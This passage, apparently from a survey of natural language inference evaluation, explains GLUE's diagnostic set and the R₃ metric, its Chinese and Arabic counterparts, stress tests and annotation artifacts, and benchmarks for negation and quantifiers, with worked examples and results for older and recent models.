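Wang and colleagues edited a natural sentence to produce each pair, then labelled the pair twice, with each sentence in turn as the premise. One example pairs "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying" with "I have never seen a hummingbird." Someone who has never seen a hummingbird has never seen one at rest, so the shorter sentence entails the longer one. In the other direction the label is neutral, because the speaker may have seen hummingbirds in flight.

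Reversing the sentences exposes models that rely on word overlap. The overlap is the same in both directions, so a model that uses nothing else gives the same answer twice, and at least one answer is wrong when the two labels differ.

The researchers also wrote several pairs from one source sentence where possible. For example, the artificial sentence "Everyone has a set of principles to live by" entails the version with "someone" in place of "everyone" and contradicts the version with "no one". In *ALUE*, Seelawi, Tuffaha and colleagues translated the artificial examples into Arabic and counted 330 of them, about 30% of the set.

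The hypotheses alone reveal little about the labels. Wang and colleagues trained two simple classifiers that saw only the hypothesis, one on SNLI and one on MultiNLI. On the diagnostic pairs, the classifiers scored 32.7% and 36.4%, close to the 33% expected from random guessing.

The 1,104 examples come from only about 550 sentence pairs, some of which share a source sentence, so the examples are not statistically independent. A standard error clustered by source sentence would therefore be safer than an ordinary one.

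### The R₃ coefficient

Accuracy is a poor measure on this set because the labels are unbalanced, and the balance differs between groups. A model that always predicts "entailment" would score 49% on predicate-argument structure and 35% on logic.

Wang and colleagues therefore report R₃, a three-class form of the Matthews correlation coefficient. It compares a model's accuracy with the accuracy it would reach by chance if it used each label equally often but assigned the labels at random:

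R₃ = ( *c*/*n* − Σ *p*ₖ*t*ₖ ) / √( (1 − Σ *p*ₖ²)(1 − Σ *t*ₖ²) ),

where *c* is the number of correct answers out of *n*, *p*ₖ is the share of pairs to which the model gives label *k*, and *t*ₖ is the share with that gold label. A perfect model scores 1, and one whose answers are unrelated to the gold labels scores about 0. With two labels, the formula gives the ordinary Matthews correlation.

Suppose a test has 20 pairs, 14 of them entailments. Model A always predicts "entailment". Model B predicts "entailment" 9 times, "neutral" 7 times and "contradiction" 4 times.

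| Gold label | Pairs | Model A correct | Model B correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 14 | 14 | 8 |
| Neutral | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Contradiction | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| **Accuracy** | | 70% | 65% |
| **R₃** | | 0 | 0.45 |

Model A has the higher accuracy, but it can't tell the labels apart. Its chance accuracy is also 70%, so the numerator is zero. The denominator is zero too, and by convention the score is then 0. Model B's chance accuracy is 0.45 × 0.7 + 0.35 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 40.5%. Its actual accuracy is 24.5 points higher, and dividing 0.245 by the denominator, 0.54, gives a score of 0.45.

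R₃ is harder to interpret than accuracy, but it can be roughly converted to accuracy. If a model predicted each of the three labels as often as it occurs in the diagnostic set, an R₃ of 0.28 would mean about 53% accuracy and an R₃ of 0.80 about 87%.

### The 2018 baselines

Wang and colleagues tested 17 models, all older than BERT. The table gives R₃ × 100 for seven of them. ELMo and CoVe, which were trained on other tasks, represent each word in its context. GenSen is a pretrained sentence encoder.

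| Model | All pairs | Lexical semantics | Predicate-argument | Logic | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of word vectors | 9 | 6 | 13 | 5 | 10 |
| GenSen | 20 | 28 | 26 | 14 | 12 |
| BiLSTM | 21 | 25 | 24 | 16 | 16 |
| BiLSTM + ELMo | 20 | 20 | 21 | 14 | 17 |
| BiLSTM + attention | 25 | 24 | 30 | 20 | 14 |
| BiLSTM + attention + ELMo | 28 | 30 | 35 | 23 | 14 |
| BiLSTM + CoVe, trained on all GLUE tasks | 18 | 15 | 11 | 18 | 27 |

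For comparison, six language researchers each labelled 100 examples and scored 80 on average. There are no human scores for the individual groups, so the models' low scores on logic could partly reflect pairs that people also find hard.

Small differences between scores in the table are unreliable. A score near 20 on the 284 knowledge pairs has a margin of about nine points either way from sampling error alone. Wang and colleagues also trained each model three times and tested only the run that did best on development data, so the spread across runs is unknown.

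The GLUE paper concluded that attention between the two sentences affected the diagnostic scores more than ELMo or CoVe did. This holds for models trained only on MultiNLI, where attention raised the BiLSTM's score from 21 to 25 and ELMo alone did not help. But for the BiLSTM trained on all GLUE tasks together, attention lowered the score from 20 to 18.

On the fine-grained tags, most models did well on universal quantifiers, usually scoring 70 or more. Wang and colleagues looked at the examples and found that a word such as "all" was often enough to predict the label. Double negation was much harder. ELMo raised the BiLSTM's score from 4 to 42, but the corresponding model trained on all tasks scored only 2, so the gain was not reliable.

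Some fine-grained tags probably cover very few pairs. Eight of the 17 models score −15 on restrictivity, and the 12 BiLSTM models have only three different scores among them on downward monotone pairs. So many ties are likely only if the models differ by one or two answers or if the models nearly always give the same label.

The errors on downward monotone pairs are more informative than the scores. Wang and colleagues found that models with attention treated a deleted word or a more general term as a sign of entailment, even where negation reverses the direction. Such a model would label "I have no pet squirrels" as entailing "I have no pets". *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (2025) credits the diagnostic set with exposing models' reliance on word overlap. These errors support that view, although HANS tests for this reliance more directly.

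Wang and colleagues warn that diagnostic scores do not predict performance in applications. Scores on ordinary test data don't predict diagnostic scores well either. The BiLSTM with ELMo was correct on 72.9% of matched MultiNLI pairs and the plain BiLSTM trained on all tasks on 65.4%, yet both scored 20 on the diagnostic set.

### Chinese and Arabic versions

*CLUE* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2020), a Chinese benchmark, includes a diagnostic set. Linguists wrote the pairs by hand, and some of the phenomena are specific to Chinese. The set has nine categories: anaphora, argument structure, common sense, comparatives, double negation, lexical semantics, monotonicity, negation and the time of events. It has no finer tags.

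AL Jallad and colleagues give counts for CLUE that add up to 514 pairs, but their table lists some beside categories that CLUE doesn't have, such as ellipsis and adjectives. If the last five counts follow CLUE's alphabetical order, they are 50 for comparatives, 24 for double negation, 60 for monotonicity, 78 for negation and 54 for time.

The Arabic set, ALUE, follows GLUE more closely. Seelawi and colleagues started from GLUE's categories, searched Arabic texts for sentences with suitable patterns and edited them into pairs. Including the 330 translated examples, the set has about 1,100 pairs.

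Translation can change the correct label. In English, "John didn't break the vase" contradicts "The vase was broken by John." Arabic passives usually leave out the person who acted, so the natural Arabic equivalent of the second sentence means "The vase was broken." The translated pair is neutral, since somebody else may have broken the vase, and a test that kept the English label would mark a correct answer wrong.

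ArabicBERT, the best of seven Arabic baselines, had an R₃ of 19.6 on the same 0 to 100 scale. It scored 28 on predicate-argument structure and between 13 and 15 on each of the other three groups. All seven models scored below zero on double negation. Seelawi and colleagues suggest that Arabic expresses it with so many function words that the models generalise poorly. Limited training data may also be a cause, because ALUE provides only 5,000 translated NLI pairs for training, compared with nearly 400,000 in MultiNLI.

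### How different sets classify ellipsis

Ellipsis, in which a speaker leaves out words that the listener can fill in, illustrates the practical effect of having no standard categories. In GLUE's example, people "can imagine no other leader", with the words "than Putin" left out. A hypothesis that adds "than Putin" is an entailment, while one that adds "than themselves" is a contradiction.

| Diagnostic set | Where ellipsis belongs |
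|---|---|
| FraCaS (1996) | A main category with 55 problems |
| A trial set of 90 pairs by Bentivogli and colleagues (2010) | Under discourse, with "elliptic expression" also under reasoning |
| GLUE (2018) | A fine tag under predicate-argument structure, separate from anaphora |
| CLUE (2020) | No category |
| ALUE (2021) | Unclear: AL Jallad and colleagues describe it as a fine tag, but leave it out of their list of ALUE's tags |

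A model that can't fill in missing words would have a low ellipsis score on FraCaS. On GLUE, the same weakness would slightly lower its score for predicate-argument structure. A reader who saw only the four group scores could not identify the cause. On CLUE, no category score would reveal it. AL Jallad and colleagues propose that linguists develop a common hierarchy, comparable to an industrial standard.

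World knowledge is hard to isolate as a category because it is part of almost every inference. FraCaS leaves it out as far as possible, while GLUE and ALUE give it its own group. Recognising that two cities can't both be the capital of France requires knowledge of capitals, but a sentence pair about negation or quantifiers may also require some world knowledge.

### Language models on the two-label version

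Many later studies merge neutral and contradiction into a single "not entailment" label. AL Jallad and colleagues quote advice from GLUE's creators that merging them avoids arguments about whether two sentences describe the same event, since those arguments nearly always affect only the choice between neutral and contradiction. The two-label version has 460 entailments and 644 non-entailments.

Torres-Moreno and Hermosillo-Valadez (2026), in *Semantic Abstraction for Natural Language Inference*, used this version to test six small language models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Phi-3 families. They wanted to know whether information about word relations would improve the models' answers. Their method has four steps:

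1. A program extracts the nouns and verbs from both sentences, along with their modifiers.
2. It looks up how the words are related in ConceptNet, a public database of everyday concepts.
3. It sorts the results into four groups. In the first, the hypothesis uses an equivalent or more general term ("dog" to "animal"). The second contains opposites and alternatives ("dog" and "cat"), the third more specific terms ("animal" to "dog"), and the fourth words with no known relation.
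4. The language model labels the pair four times, once with each group in its prompt, and a decision tree combines the four answers.

Across the six models, the method corrected 13% to 26% of the original errors and turned 3% to 12% of the original correct answers into errors. For Llama 3.2 and Phi-3 Medium, the study reports accuracy and an F1 score for each label. With two labels, F1 equals 2*c*/(2*c* + *e*), where *c* is the number of correct answers on pairs with that label and *e* is the total number of errors. This formula lets us recover the counts below and calculate the Matthews correlation.

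| Model and method | Accuracy (%) | Entailments correct (of 460) | Non-entailments correct (of 644) | Matthews correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "not entailment" | 58.3 | 0 | 644 | 0 |
| Vega v2 | 43.3 | 411 | 67 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.2 alone | 60.0 | 399 | 262 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.2, all relations in one prompt | 61.5 | 399 | 280 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.2, full method | 63.5 | 342 | 359 | 0.30 |
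| Phi-3 Medium alone | 76.8 | 435 | 413 | 0.59 |
| Phi-3 Medium, all relations in one prompt | 77.4 | 442 | 412 | 0.61 |
| Phi-3 Medium, full method | 77.9 | 432 | 428 | 0.60 |

The full method raised Llama 3.2's accuracy by 3.5 points but left its Matthews correlation at 0.30. The model got 97 more non-entailments right and 57 more entailments wrong. It gave the more common label, non-entailment, more often without getting better at telling the two labels apart. The decision tree may have caused this shift, because it learns from labelled pairs and can pick up how often each label occurs.

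Putting all the relations in one prompt, without the tree, gave a slightly higher Matthews correlation than the full method for both models. For Phi-3 Medium, the full method corrected about 37 wrong answers and made about 25 correct ones wrong, which is weak evidence of an improvement (McNemar's test, *p* ≈ 0.16).

Vega v2 ranked first on the RTE inference task but labeled nearly every example in the diagnostic set as entailment. Given its RTE ranking, this poor result may reflect a technical fault rather than poor inference ability.

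The study's tables break the results down by label but not by linguistic category, so they can't show whether the word relations helped most with lexical semantics, as one would expect, or whether they worsened performance on logic. The method could plausibly hurt performance on downward monotone pairs, because its prompt associates more general terms with entailment, and negation reverses that rule.

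### Inference questions in LALA

*The LALA Benchmark* (Foster, McGillivray and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger models differently, with 236 open-ended questions about language and literature. The 17 models included Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Experts scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 against an ideal answer, and the scores below are percentages of the maximum.

Across the three main groups of questions, the models averaged 45.3% on logical relations in ordinary language, 39.2% on other areas of linguistics, and 36.9% on texts and literature. Within logic, they averaged 48.1% on 39 questions about propositional logic and 49.5% on 11 about conditionals. These averages include two base models, which had no training in following instructions and scored under 3% overall, so the other 15 models averaged higher.

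In one question, an argument appears to follow a familiar logical pattern, but its premise is about the past and its conclusion is about the future. Thirteen of the 17 answers received partial credit. Foster and colleagues report that the models often recognised the pattern without explaining the change of tense. A reader could not tell from a one-word NLI label whether a model had noticed the change.

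Logic tended to be the weakest group on the GLUE diagnostic set in 2018 but was the strongest in LALA. This does not prove that logic has improved more than other skills, because LALA requires explanations instead of labels and its other questions cover quite different subjects, including phonology and *Othello*.

### What a public test can still show

Anyone can download the GLUE diagnostic pairs and their labels, so a recent language model may have been trained on them. Torres-Moreno and Hermosillo-Valadez suggest this as one reason their method helped the stronger models less, but they did not test it. Stronger models might also gain less because they have already learned more of the word relations.

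Exposure makes high scores harder to interpret than low ones. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to a share *m* of the pairs and gets a share *q* of the others right. Its measured accuracy is then

*a* = *m* + (1 − *m*)*q*, so *q* = (*a* − *m*)/(1 − *m*).

A model with 79% accuracy that has memorised 30% of the pairs gets only 70% of the others right. If it has memorised 60%, it gets 48% of the others right. The measured accuracy is therefore an upper limit on *q*, ignoring sampling error and assuming that exposure never makes an answer worse. Llama 3.2's 262 correct answers on 644 non-entailments are good evidence of a weakness whether or not it had seen the pairs. Phi-3 Medium's higher score is weaker evidence of skill, because memorisation may have raised it.

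Overlap with training data can still distort a comparison of two models on the same pairs, because one may have been trained on more of them. It can also distort a comparison of categories within one model. The artificial examples resemble textbook sentences and are concentrated in certain phenomena, so the training data could help the model more in some categories than in others.

A more useful check is to write a new version of each pair with the same structure but different names, objects and settings, and to keep the new pairs private. A clear fall in accuracy on the new pairs would suggest that the model had memorised some of the originals. An expert has to check every new label, because small changes can alter the inference. For example, "Ana met Ben" entails "Ben met Ana", but "Ana admired Ben" does not entail "Ben admired Ana".

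The check is more reliable for the four broad groups than for the fine-grained tags. A five-point drop in accuracy on the 364 logic pairs means about 18 fewer correct answers. On a tag with 30 pairs, the same drop means one or two fewer, which could easily be chance.

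## Stress tests and negation tests

Category tags can only suggest why a model makes errors, so stress tests use new pairs to isolate and test one suspected cause at a time.

Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018), in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, built six stress tests based on the errors of one model, the best single system in the RepEval competition. They took samples of 100 MultiNLI pairs that this model had mislabelled and sorted them by apparent cause. These are the shares for the matched pairs:

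| Apparent cause | Share | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 29% | "Entailment" for unrelated sentences with many shared words, or "neutral" for an entailment with few |
| No clear source | 26% | None |
| Negation | 13% | "Contradiction" for an entailed or neutral pair containing "no" or "not" |
| Real-world knowledge | 12% | Failing to connect "it was still night" with the sun not having risen |
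| Ambiguity | 6% | A pair whose label is unclear to people too |
| Antonyms | 5% | Missing a contradiction between "show it" and "hide it" |
| Numerical reasoning | 4% | Missing a contradiction between $200,000 and $900,000 |
| Length mismatch | 3% | A wrong label where the premise is much longer than the hypothesis |
| Grammar | 3% | A wrong label where a sentence has a spelling or agreement error |

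The shares add up to 101%, so one figure is probably wrong. They are also imprecise, since the 95% interval for 13 pairs out of 100 is 8% to 21%. More importantly, the causes are guesses. Nobody checked whether the model would have labelled the 13 negation pairs correctly without the negation, and a quarter of the errors had no apparent cause.

### How the six tests work

Naik and colleagues built tests for the causes of error that a program could reproduce. They left out real-world knowledge because a large test of it would need human writers.

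| Test | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | Replace a word in a sentence with its opposite. | I love the Cinderella story. → I hate the Cinderella story. |
| Numerical reasoning | Change a number, add "more than" or "less than", or do both. | Tim has 350 pounds of cement. → Tim has less than 750 pounds of cement. |
| Word overlap | Add "and true is true" to the hypothesis. | The country's history has been turbulent and true is true. |
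| Negation | Add "and false is not true" to the hypothesis. | The country's history has been turbulent and false is not true. |
| Length mismatch | Add "and true is true" five times to the premise. | Possibly no other country has had such a turbulent history and true is true... |
| Spelling | Swap two neighbouring letters in a word of the hypothesis, or replace a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard. | I saw Tipper with him at teh movie. |

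The added phrases are always true, so the gold label of the original MultiNLI pair still applies. Every antonym pair has the gold label "contradiction". The numerical test has 7,596 pairs built on sentences from algebra problems, with equal numbers for each label. Its neutral pairs are entailed pairs with the premise and hypothesis swapped. For example, if Tim has less than 750 pounds of cement, he may or may not have 350.

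The next table gives accuracy in percent for six models that encode the two sentences separately. The MultiNLI column shows accuracy on the matched development pairs.

| Model | MultiNLI | Antonyms | Numerical | Word overlap | Negation | Length | Spelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single RepEval system | 74.2 | 15.1 | 21.2 | 47.2 | 39.5 | 48.2 | 51.1 |
| BiLSTMs with gated attention | 73.7 | 11.6 | 30.3 | 58.3 | 52.4 | 63.7 | 68.3 |
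| Rivercorners | 71.3 | 36.4 | 30.2 | 53.7 | 49.5 | 48.6 | 66.6 |
| InferSent | 70.3 | 14.4 | 28.8 | 50.0 | 46.8 | 58.7 | 58.3 |
| Plain BiLSTM | 70.2 | 13.2 | 31.3 | 57.0 | 51.4 | 49.7 | 65.0 |
| Sum of word vectors | 63.5 | 6.3 | 30.3 | 53.6 | 43.7 | 48.0 | 60.3 |
| **Average fall from MultiNLI** | | 54.4 | 41.9 | 17.2 | 23.3 | 17.7 | 8.9 |

The most accurate model on MultiNLI scores lowest on four of the six tests. This comparison is slightly biased against that model because Naik and colleagues chose the tests by studying its errors.

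### High scores and low scores with the wrong cause

Naik and colleagues note that baseline models average 67% on the MultiNLI pairs tagged for antonyms, although that figure comes from very few pairs. But on the antonym stress test, the plain BiLSTM scores 13%. The two sentences in each test pair differ by a single word, and the models usually answer "entailment", which accounts for about 86% of their errors. A model that answered "contradiction" to everything would score 100%, so a high score on this test would not prove skill.

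Training data partly explains why some antonym pairs are harder than others. Naik and colleagues compared pairs that both the best and the worst model classified correctly with pairs that both misclassified. About 90% of the easy pairs appeared in contradictions in the training data, compared with 57% of the hard pairs.

On the numerical test, all six models score below the 33% expected from guessing. They again tend to predict "entailment" when the two sentences share many words. They also tend to predict "contradiction" for entailment pairs that contain "more than" or "less than", perhaps because crowd workers often used these phrases to write contradictions.

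Liu and colleagues found that three rules solve 82% of this test without any arithmetic:

1. If neither sentence contains "more than" or "less than", answer "contradiction".
2. If the premise contains one of these phrases, answer "neutral".
3. Otherwise, answer "entailment".

(Their paper reverses the premise and hypothesis, which does not match how Naik and colleagues built the pairs.) After training on 100 pairs from the test, ESIM did as well on the test as it had originally done on MultiNLI, but its accuracy on MultiNLI fell substantially. The model had probably learned rules like these, which do not work on ordinary text.

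### Why "and false is not true" lowers accuracy

On the negation test, Naik and colleagues found that the models answered "neutral" too often. They found no increase in false "contradiction" answers, the error that should have increased if the word "not" had misled the models. This suggests that the extra words mattered more than the negation. A model that treats shared words as a sign of entailment will become less confident when the hypothesis gains several words missing from the premise. HANS shows the same reliance on shared words in ordinary sentences.

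The word overlap test can serve as a control for the negation test, because its added phrase, "and true is true", contains no negation. It lowered accuracy by 17 points on average, compared with 23 for the negation test, so about three quarters of the 23-point drop would probably have happened without the "not". Even the remaining six points may not be due to negation, since the negation test's longer phrase also adds the word "false".

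Naik and colleagues then retrained the plain BiLSTM on the original training pairs plus a copy of each with "and false is not true" added. Its accuracy on the negation test rose from 51% to 69%, almost its usual level. But it scored only 49% when the test used "green is not red" instead, so the network had learned to ignore only the phrase it was trained on. ESIM may have learned no more than this when it recovered after training on 100 altered pairs, because Liu and colleagues tested it on the phrase it had just seen.

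### Clues in the hypothesis

Williams and colleagues found that their models did slightly better than average on MultiNLI pairs containing ordinary negation. They suspected that the models were using negation as a clue to contradiction, which was the label of 48% of those pairs.

In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier to predict the label from the hypothesis alone, without the premise. Its accuracy was 67.0% on SNLI, 53.9% on matched MultiNLI and 52.3% on mismatched MultiNLI, compared with 34 to 35% for always choosing the most common label.

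To find the words that reveal the label, they calculated pointwise mutual information:

PMI(word, label) = log [ *p*(word, label) / ( *p*(word) *p*(label) ) ].

This equals the logarithm of *p*(label | word) / *p*(label), so it is positive when a label is more common among hypotheses with the word than among all hypotheses. For MultiNLI's negation tag as a whole, the ratio is about 0.48/0.33, or 1.4.

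"Nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" were strong signs of contradiction. Generic words such as "animal" and "outdoors" pointed to entailment, while "because" and adjectives such as "tall" and "popular" pointed to neutral. Length was also a clue, since half of the SNLI hypotheses with at least 12 words or punctuation marks were neutral.

Some of these clues may come from the instructions given to SNLI's workers. Gururangan and colleagues think the example in those instructions, which included "animals outdoors" and puppies running "to catch a stick", encouraged workers to write generic entailments and to add purposes to neutral sentences.

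They then divided each test set into easy pairs, which the hypothesis-only classifier labelled correctly, and hard pairs, which it got wrong. On matched MultiNLI, ESIM scored 86% on the easy pairs and 59% on the hard ones, while DIIN scored 88% and 64%. Both models score far above chance on the hard pairs, so they must also use the premise, but the clues clearly raise their overall scores.

The hard pairs are also biased. If contradictions containing "no" are mostly easy, the hard pairs containing "no" will mostly be entailed or neutral, so treating "no" as a sign of contradiction becomes misleading. Gururangan and colleagues therefore suggest balancing clues across the labels instead of deleting the easy pairs.

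### A model that answers "contradiction" at every "not"

A small example shows how a clue can hide a failure. Suppose 100 pairs have a negation tag and 48 of them are contradictions, the same share as in MultiNLI. The other numbers in this example are invented. A model answers "contradiction" whenever the hypothesis contains "not", and it is right on 70% of all other pairs, with or without negation.

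| Where "not" appears | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the hypothesis | 42 | 9 | 9 | 42 of 60 |
| Only in the premise | 6 | 17 | 17 | 28 of 40 |
| **Total** | 48 | 26 | 26 | 70 of 100 |

For 60 of the 100 pairs, the model never compares the two sentences. Its equal scores of 70% on the negation tag and 70% elsewhere may therefore not show that negation is no harder than anything else.

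Separating the results by label reveals the shortcut. In the first row, the model gets all 42 contradictions right and all 18 other pairs wrong, and its R₃ is zero. If that row had 20 pairs with each label, the model would get 20 of the 60 right, and its score on the tag would fall to 48%.

### Negations that change the answer

Many negations in MultiNLI have no effect on the label. In *An Analysis of Natural Language Inference Benchmarks through the Lens of Negation*, Hossain, Kovatchev and colleagues (2020) examined 100 MultiNLI pairs with negation and judged whether removing it would change the label. It would not in 52% of the pairs overall, or in 83% of neutral pairs, 78% of entailed pairs and 24% of contradictions. A model could therefore do well on most neutral and entailed pairs by ignoring negation, and on contradictions by treating it as a sign of contradiction.

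Hossain and colleagues also criticise the stress test for adding negations that are unrealistic and that a model only has to ignore. A related objection is that the test measures how models handle odd text, since hardly anyone would write "and false is not true" after a remark about a country's history.

Naik and colleagues anticipated this second objection and asked people to label some of the altered pairs. Their labels matched the gold label for 91% of word overlap pairs and 85% of length pairs, close to the 89% agreement on MultiNLI. Naik and colleagues don't report agreement for the negation test, but its sentences are similar to those in the other two. People can evidently ignore the odd phrases, so the models are less robust than people. The first objection still stands, because ignoring an irrelevant negation is a different skill from interpreting a relevant one.

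A fairer test of that skill uses ordinary sentences in which the negation matters. Hossain and colleagues took 500 pairs from each of three corpora (MultiNLI, SNLI and a collection of RTE sets) and added "not" to the main verb of the premise, the hypothesis or both. This gave 4,500 new pairs, which they labelled by hand. Two examples show why the labels needed human judgement:

| Original premise and hypothesis | Original label | Premise negated | Hypothesis negated | Both negated |
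|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lot upon which it is built had been vacant. → The lot had been vacant. | Entailment | Contradiction | Contradiction | Entailment |
| Two people are working on computers. → Two people are near the computers. | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | Neutral |

Two negations restore the original label in the first example but not in the second, because people who are not working on computers may still be near them.

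In *Not another Negation Benchmark*, Truong, Cohn and colleagues (2022) compared these pairs with existing ones. They trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on MultiNLI. Its F1, which ranges from 0 to 1, was 0.86 on MultiNLI's own pairs with negation but only 0.68 on the new pairs derived from MultiNLI, and it fell for all three labels. Most of the new sentences are plain English on the same subjects as before, so strange wording is unlikely to explain much of this fall.

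Negation also causes errors in tasks other than NLI. In *An Analysis of Negation in Natural Language Understanding Corpora*, Hossain, Chinnappa and Blanco studied eight corpora for six language tasks. Models did substantially worse on examples with negation, especially when the negation was important to the answer.

### Negation of part of a sentence

Negating the main verb usually reverses a whole statement, but other negations, which linguists call sub-clausal, affect only part of it. In "They saw not one but three dolphins", "not" applies only to "one", so the sentence still means that they saw dolphins. Truong and colleagues built the NaN-NLI test set for sub-clausal negation.

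One negation test set contains 258 pairs built from 48 premises, mostly examples from a chapter on negation in a reference grammar of English. Its creators wrote about five hypotheses for each premise, changing the wording as little as possible, for example by moving "not" or replacing a quantifier. Two of them labelled the pairs. Their agreement before discussion was 0.86 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

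RoBERTa trained on MultiNLI had an F1 of 0.58 on NaN-NLI and only 0.21 on its neutral pairs. Further training on the verb-negation pairs raised the overall F1 to 0.63, but the model still labelled every hypothesis correctly for only 14 of the 48 premises. The table gives the error rates after this further training by the type of negation in the premise.

| Negation in the premise | Example | Error rate |
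|---|---|---|
| "Not" with a quantifier | not all, not one, not many | 56% |
| "Not" with a negative prefix | not unattractive | 42% |
| Words such as "no", "never" and "rarely" | They were friends in no time. | 33% |
| "Not" with a word of degree | not very confident | 30% |
| "Not even" and "not only" | Not even Ed approved of the plan. | 26% |
| "Not" in a clause without a verb | someone not afraid of taking risks | 8% |
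| "Not" with a prepositional phrase | Not for the first time, she felt utterly betrayed. | 7% |
| "Not" joining alternatives | not on Friday but on Saturday | 0% |
| "Not that" | not that you'll have any need of them | 0% |

Each of the low rates may be based on only a few pairs. For example, one error in 15 pairs would give a rate of 7%. Hypotheses that share a premise are also not independent.

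The difficulty with quantifiers is better supported. Just over half of the set, 133 pairs, combines negation with an expression of quantity. F1 on these pairs was 0.49, which implies roughly 0.78 on the others. The model was also wrong on 13 of the 20 pairs in which the hypothesis changed a comparative such as "more than" or "less than".

RoBERTa correctly predicted that the premise "Not one, not two, but three of them made the mistake" entails "More than two of them made the mistake". But it also predicted entailment for "More than three of them made the mistake", which contradicts the premise. Truong and colleagues suggest that the model fails to detect where the limit lies and may be responding to the word "three" in both the premise and the second hypothesis.

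Some of the gold labels for quantities are disputable. The researchers count "One of them did not make the mistake" as a contradiction of the same premise, but a fourth person may have got it right. They also say "Not two years ago this company was ranked in the top ten" contradicts a top-ten ranking one year ago. The company could have been in the top ten both times, so RoBERTa's answer, "neutral", is defensible. The true error rate on quantifiers is therefore probably somewhat lower than 56%.

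### Quantifier words

Quantifiers also cause errors without negation, according to Cui, Hershcovich and Søgaard (2022), in *Generalized Quantifiers as a Source of Error in Multilingual NLU Benchmarks*. They treat a quantifier as a relation between two sets. If *A* is the set of students and *B* the set of people who passed, then

- "some students passed" means that *A* ∩ *B* is not empty,
- "all students passed" means that *A* is a subset of *B*,
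- "most students passed" means that |*A* ∩ *B*| > |*A* \ *B*|, so more students passed than did not.

The first two need only a search for an example or an exception. "Most" requires comparing the sizes of two groups.

Cui and colleagues searched the hypotheses of SNLI, MultiNLI and the harder Adversarial NLI set for 11 kinds of quantifier, and found at least one in about 10% of the hypotheses. They then tested BERT and RoBERTa, both trained on a mixture of NLI corpora. The table gives the main results across all the test sets.

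| Quantifier in the hypothesis | Pairs | BERT (%) | RoBERTa (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| An exact number | 1,688 | 84.8 | 87.8 |
| "All" | 611 | 83.2 | 85.3 |
| "Some" | 517 | 83.4 | 83.7 |
| "More than" a number | 85 | 73.0 | 68.2 |
| "Most" | 78 | 74.4 | 80.9 |
| "Few" | 46 | 73.9 | 78.3 |
| Any of the 11 kinds | 3,131 | 83.3 | 85.5 |
| All pairs, with or without quantifiers | | 84.4 | 87.3 |

The overall effect is small, at one to two points. The lowest score in the table, for "more than" a number, is misleading because 40 of the 85 pairs come from Adversarial NLI, where RoBERTa does badly on everything. On the 37 such pairs from MultiNLI, it gets 33 right, or 89%, the same as its accuracy on MultiNLI as a whole. Its 82% on MultiNLI pairs with "most" is more likely to reflect a real weakness, though 74 pairs are too few to be confident.

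To test quantifiers more directly, Cui and colleagues wrote 100 difficult pairs and expanded them to 300 by replacing words, such as "dogs" with "cats". The best model they tested, a version of DeBERTa, scored 48%. RoBERTa trained only on MultiNLI scored 28%, but Cui and colleagues had chosen the pairs because this model was wrong or unsure about them. That selection partly explains its low score, so the other models' scores are fairer evidence.

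Changing only irrelevant words changed some answers. A version of DeBERTa correctly found a contradiction between two statements about how many children wore red tops, but got the same problem wrong after the researchers changed "red" to "beige" and "green" to "cyan". When pairs combined quantifiers with negation, most models got every pair wrong for some kinds of quantifier.

### Negation in current language models

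Simple negation is now easy for some quite small models. *Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open-weight models on short statements such as "John did not visit PlaceA", each followed by a claim to mark as true, false or impossible to determine. Three of them, Qwen3-8B, Phi-4 Mini and Gemma 3 12B, scored above 85% on all three parts of the test. With three statements to choose from, Qwen3-8B was right 98.9% of the time and Phi-4 Mini 89.4%.

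Doan and colleagues describe the correct answer with a formula. Let *p* be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one, let *c* be the same for the claim, and let *m* be 1 if both describe the same event and 0 otherwise. The product *m* × *p* × *c* is 1 if the claim is true, −1 if it is false and 0 if the answer is unknown. Given the statement "John did not visit PlaceA", the claim "John visited PlaceA" is false because 1 × (−1) × 1 = −1. For the claim "John visited PlaceB", the answer is unknown because *m* is 0.

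The other four models scored below 60% when the events did not match. A model that answers "false" in these cases is responding to the word "not" regardless of what it negates, but the researchers report only accuracy here, so the models may have made other kinds of errors.

The researchers also looked for the cause inside Qwen3-8B. They identified the part of its internal activity that seemed to represent whether the claim was negated, and replaced it with the corresponding part from another prompt. The answer changed as the formula predicts in 88% of cases, even under the least favourable of several checks. When they did the same for the statement's negation, the figure was 70%. This experiment gives more direct evidence than a stress test because it alters the suspected cause itself. However, it covers only very uniform sentences, and the formula does not deal with quantifiers.

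Older negation sets have become too easy for models trained on similar pairs. In *Not all Negation Cues are Equal*, versions of BERT and RoBERTa trained on the two sets derived from SNLI scored above 99% on several of those sets' test sections. The paper also gave models extra training in predicting whether the next sentence would contain a negation. On a question-answering test, BERT-large improved from 46.8% to 50.1% when this training used negative prefixes and suffixes, as in "unable" and "careless", but only to 48.3% when it used single words such as "not". Greater variety may explain the difference, since the training text had 167 different words with negative affixes, while "not" alone made up 42% of the single-word examples.

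Outside NLI, recent commercial models still make basic errors with negation. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked models ordinary questions and then negated versions, such as "What is not the capital of Spain?", which any city except Madrid would answer correctly. Among the questions each model had first answered correctly, GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its original answer to 52% of the negated versions and Claude Sonnet 5 to 40%. Neither is its maker's most capable model.

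The objection about odd text is somewhat persuasive here too. People rarely ask questions like "What is not the capital of Spain?", and a model might treat the "not" as a mistake. Yoon and colleagues checked that the questions were grammatical and clear, but they do not report how often people repeat the original answer.

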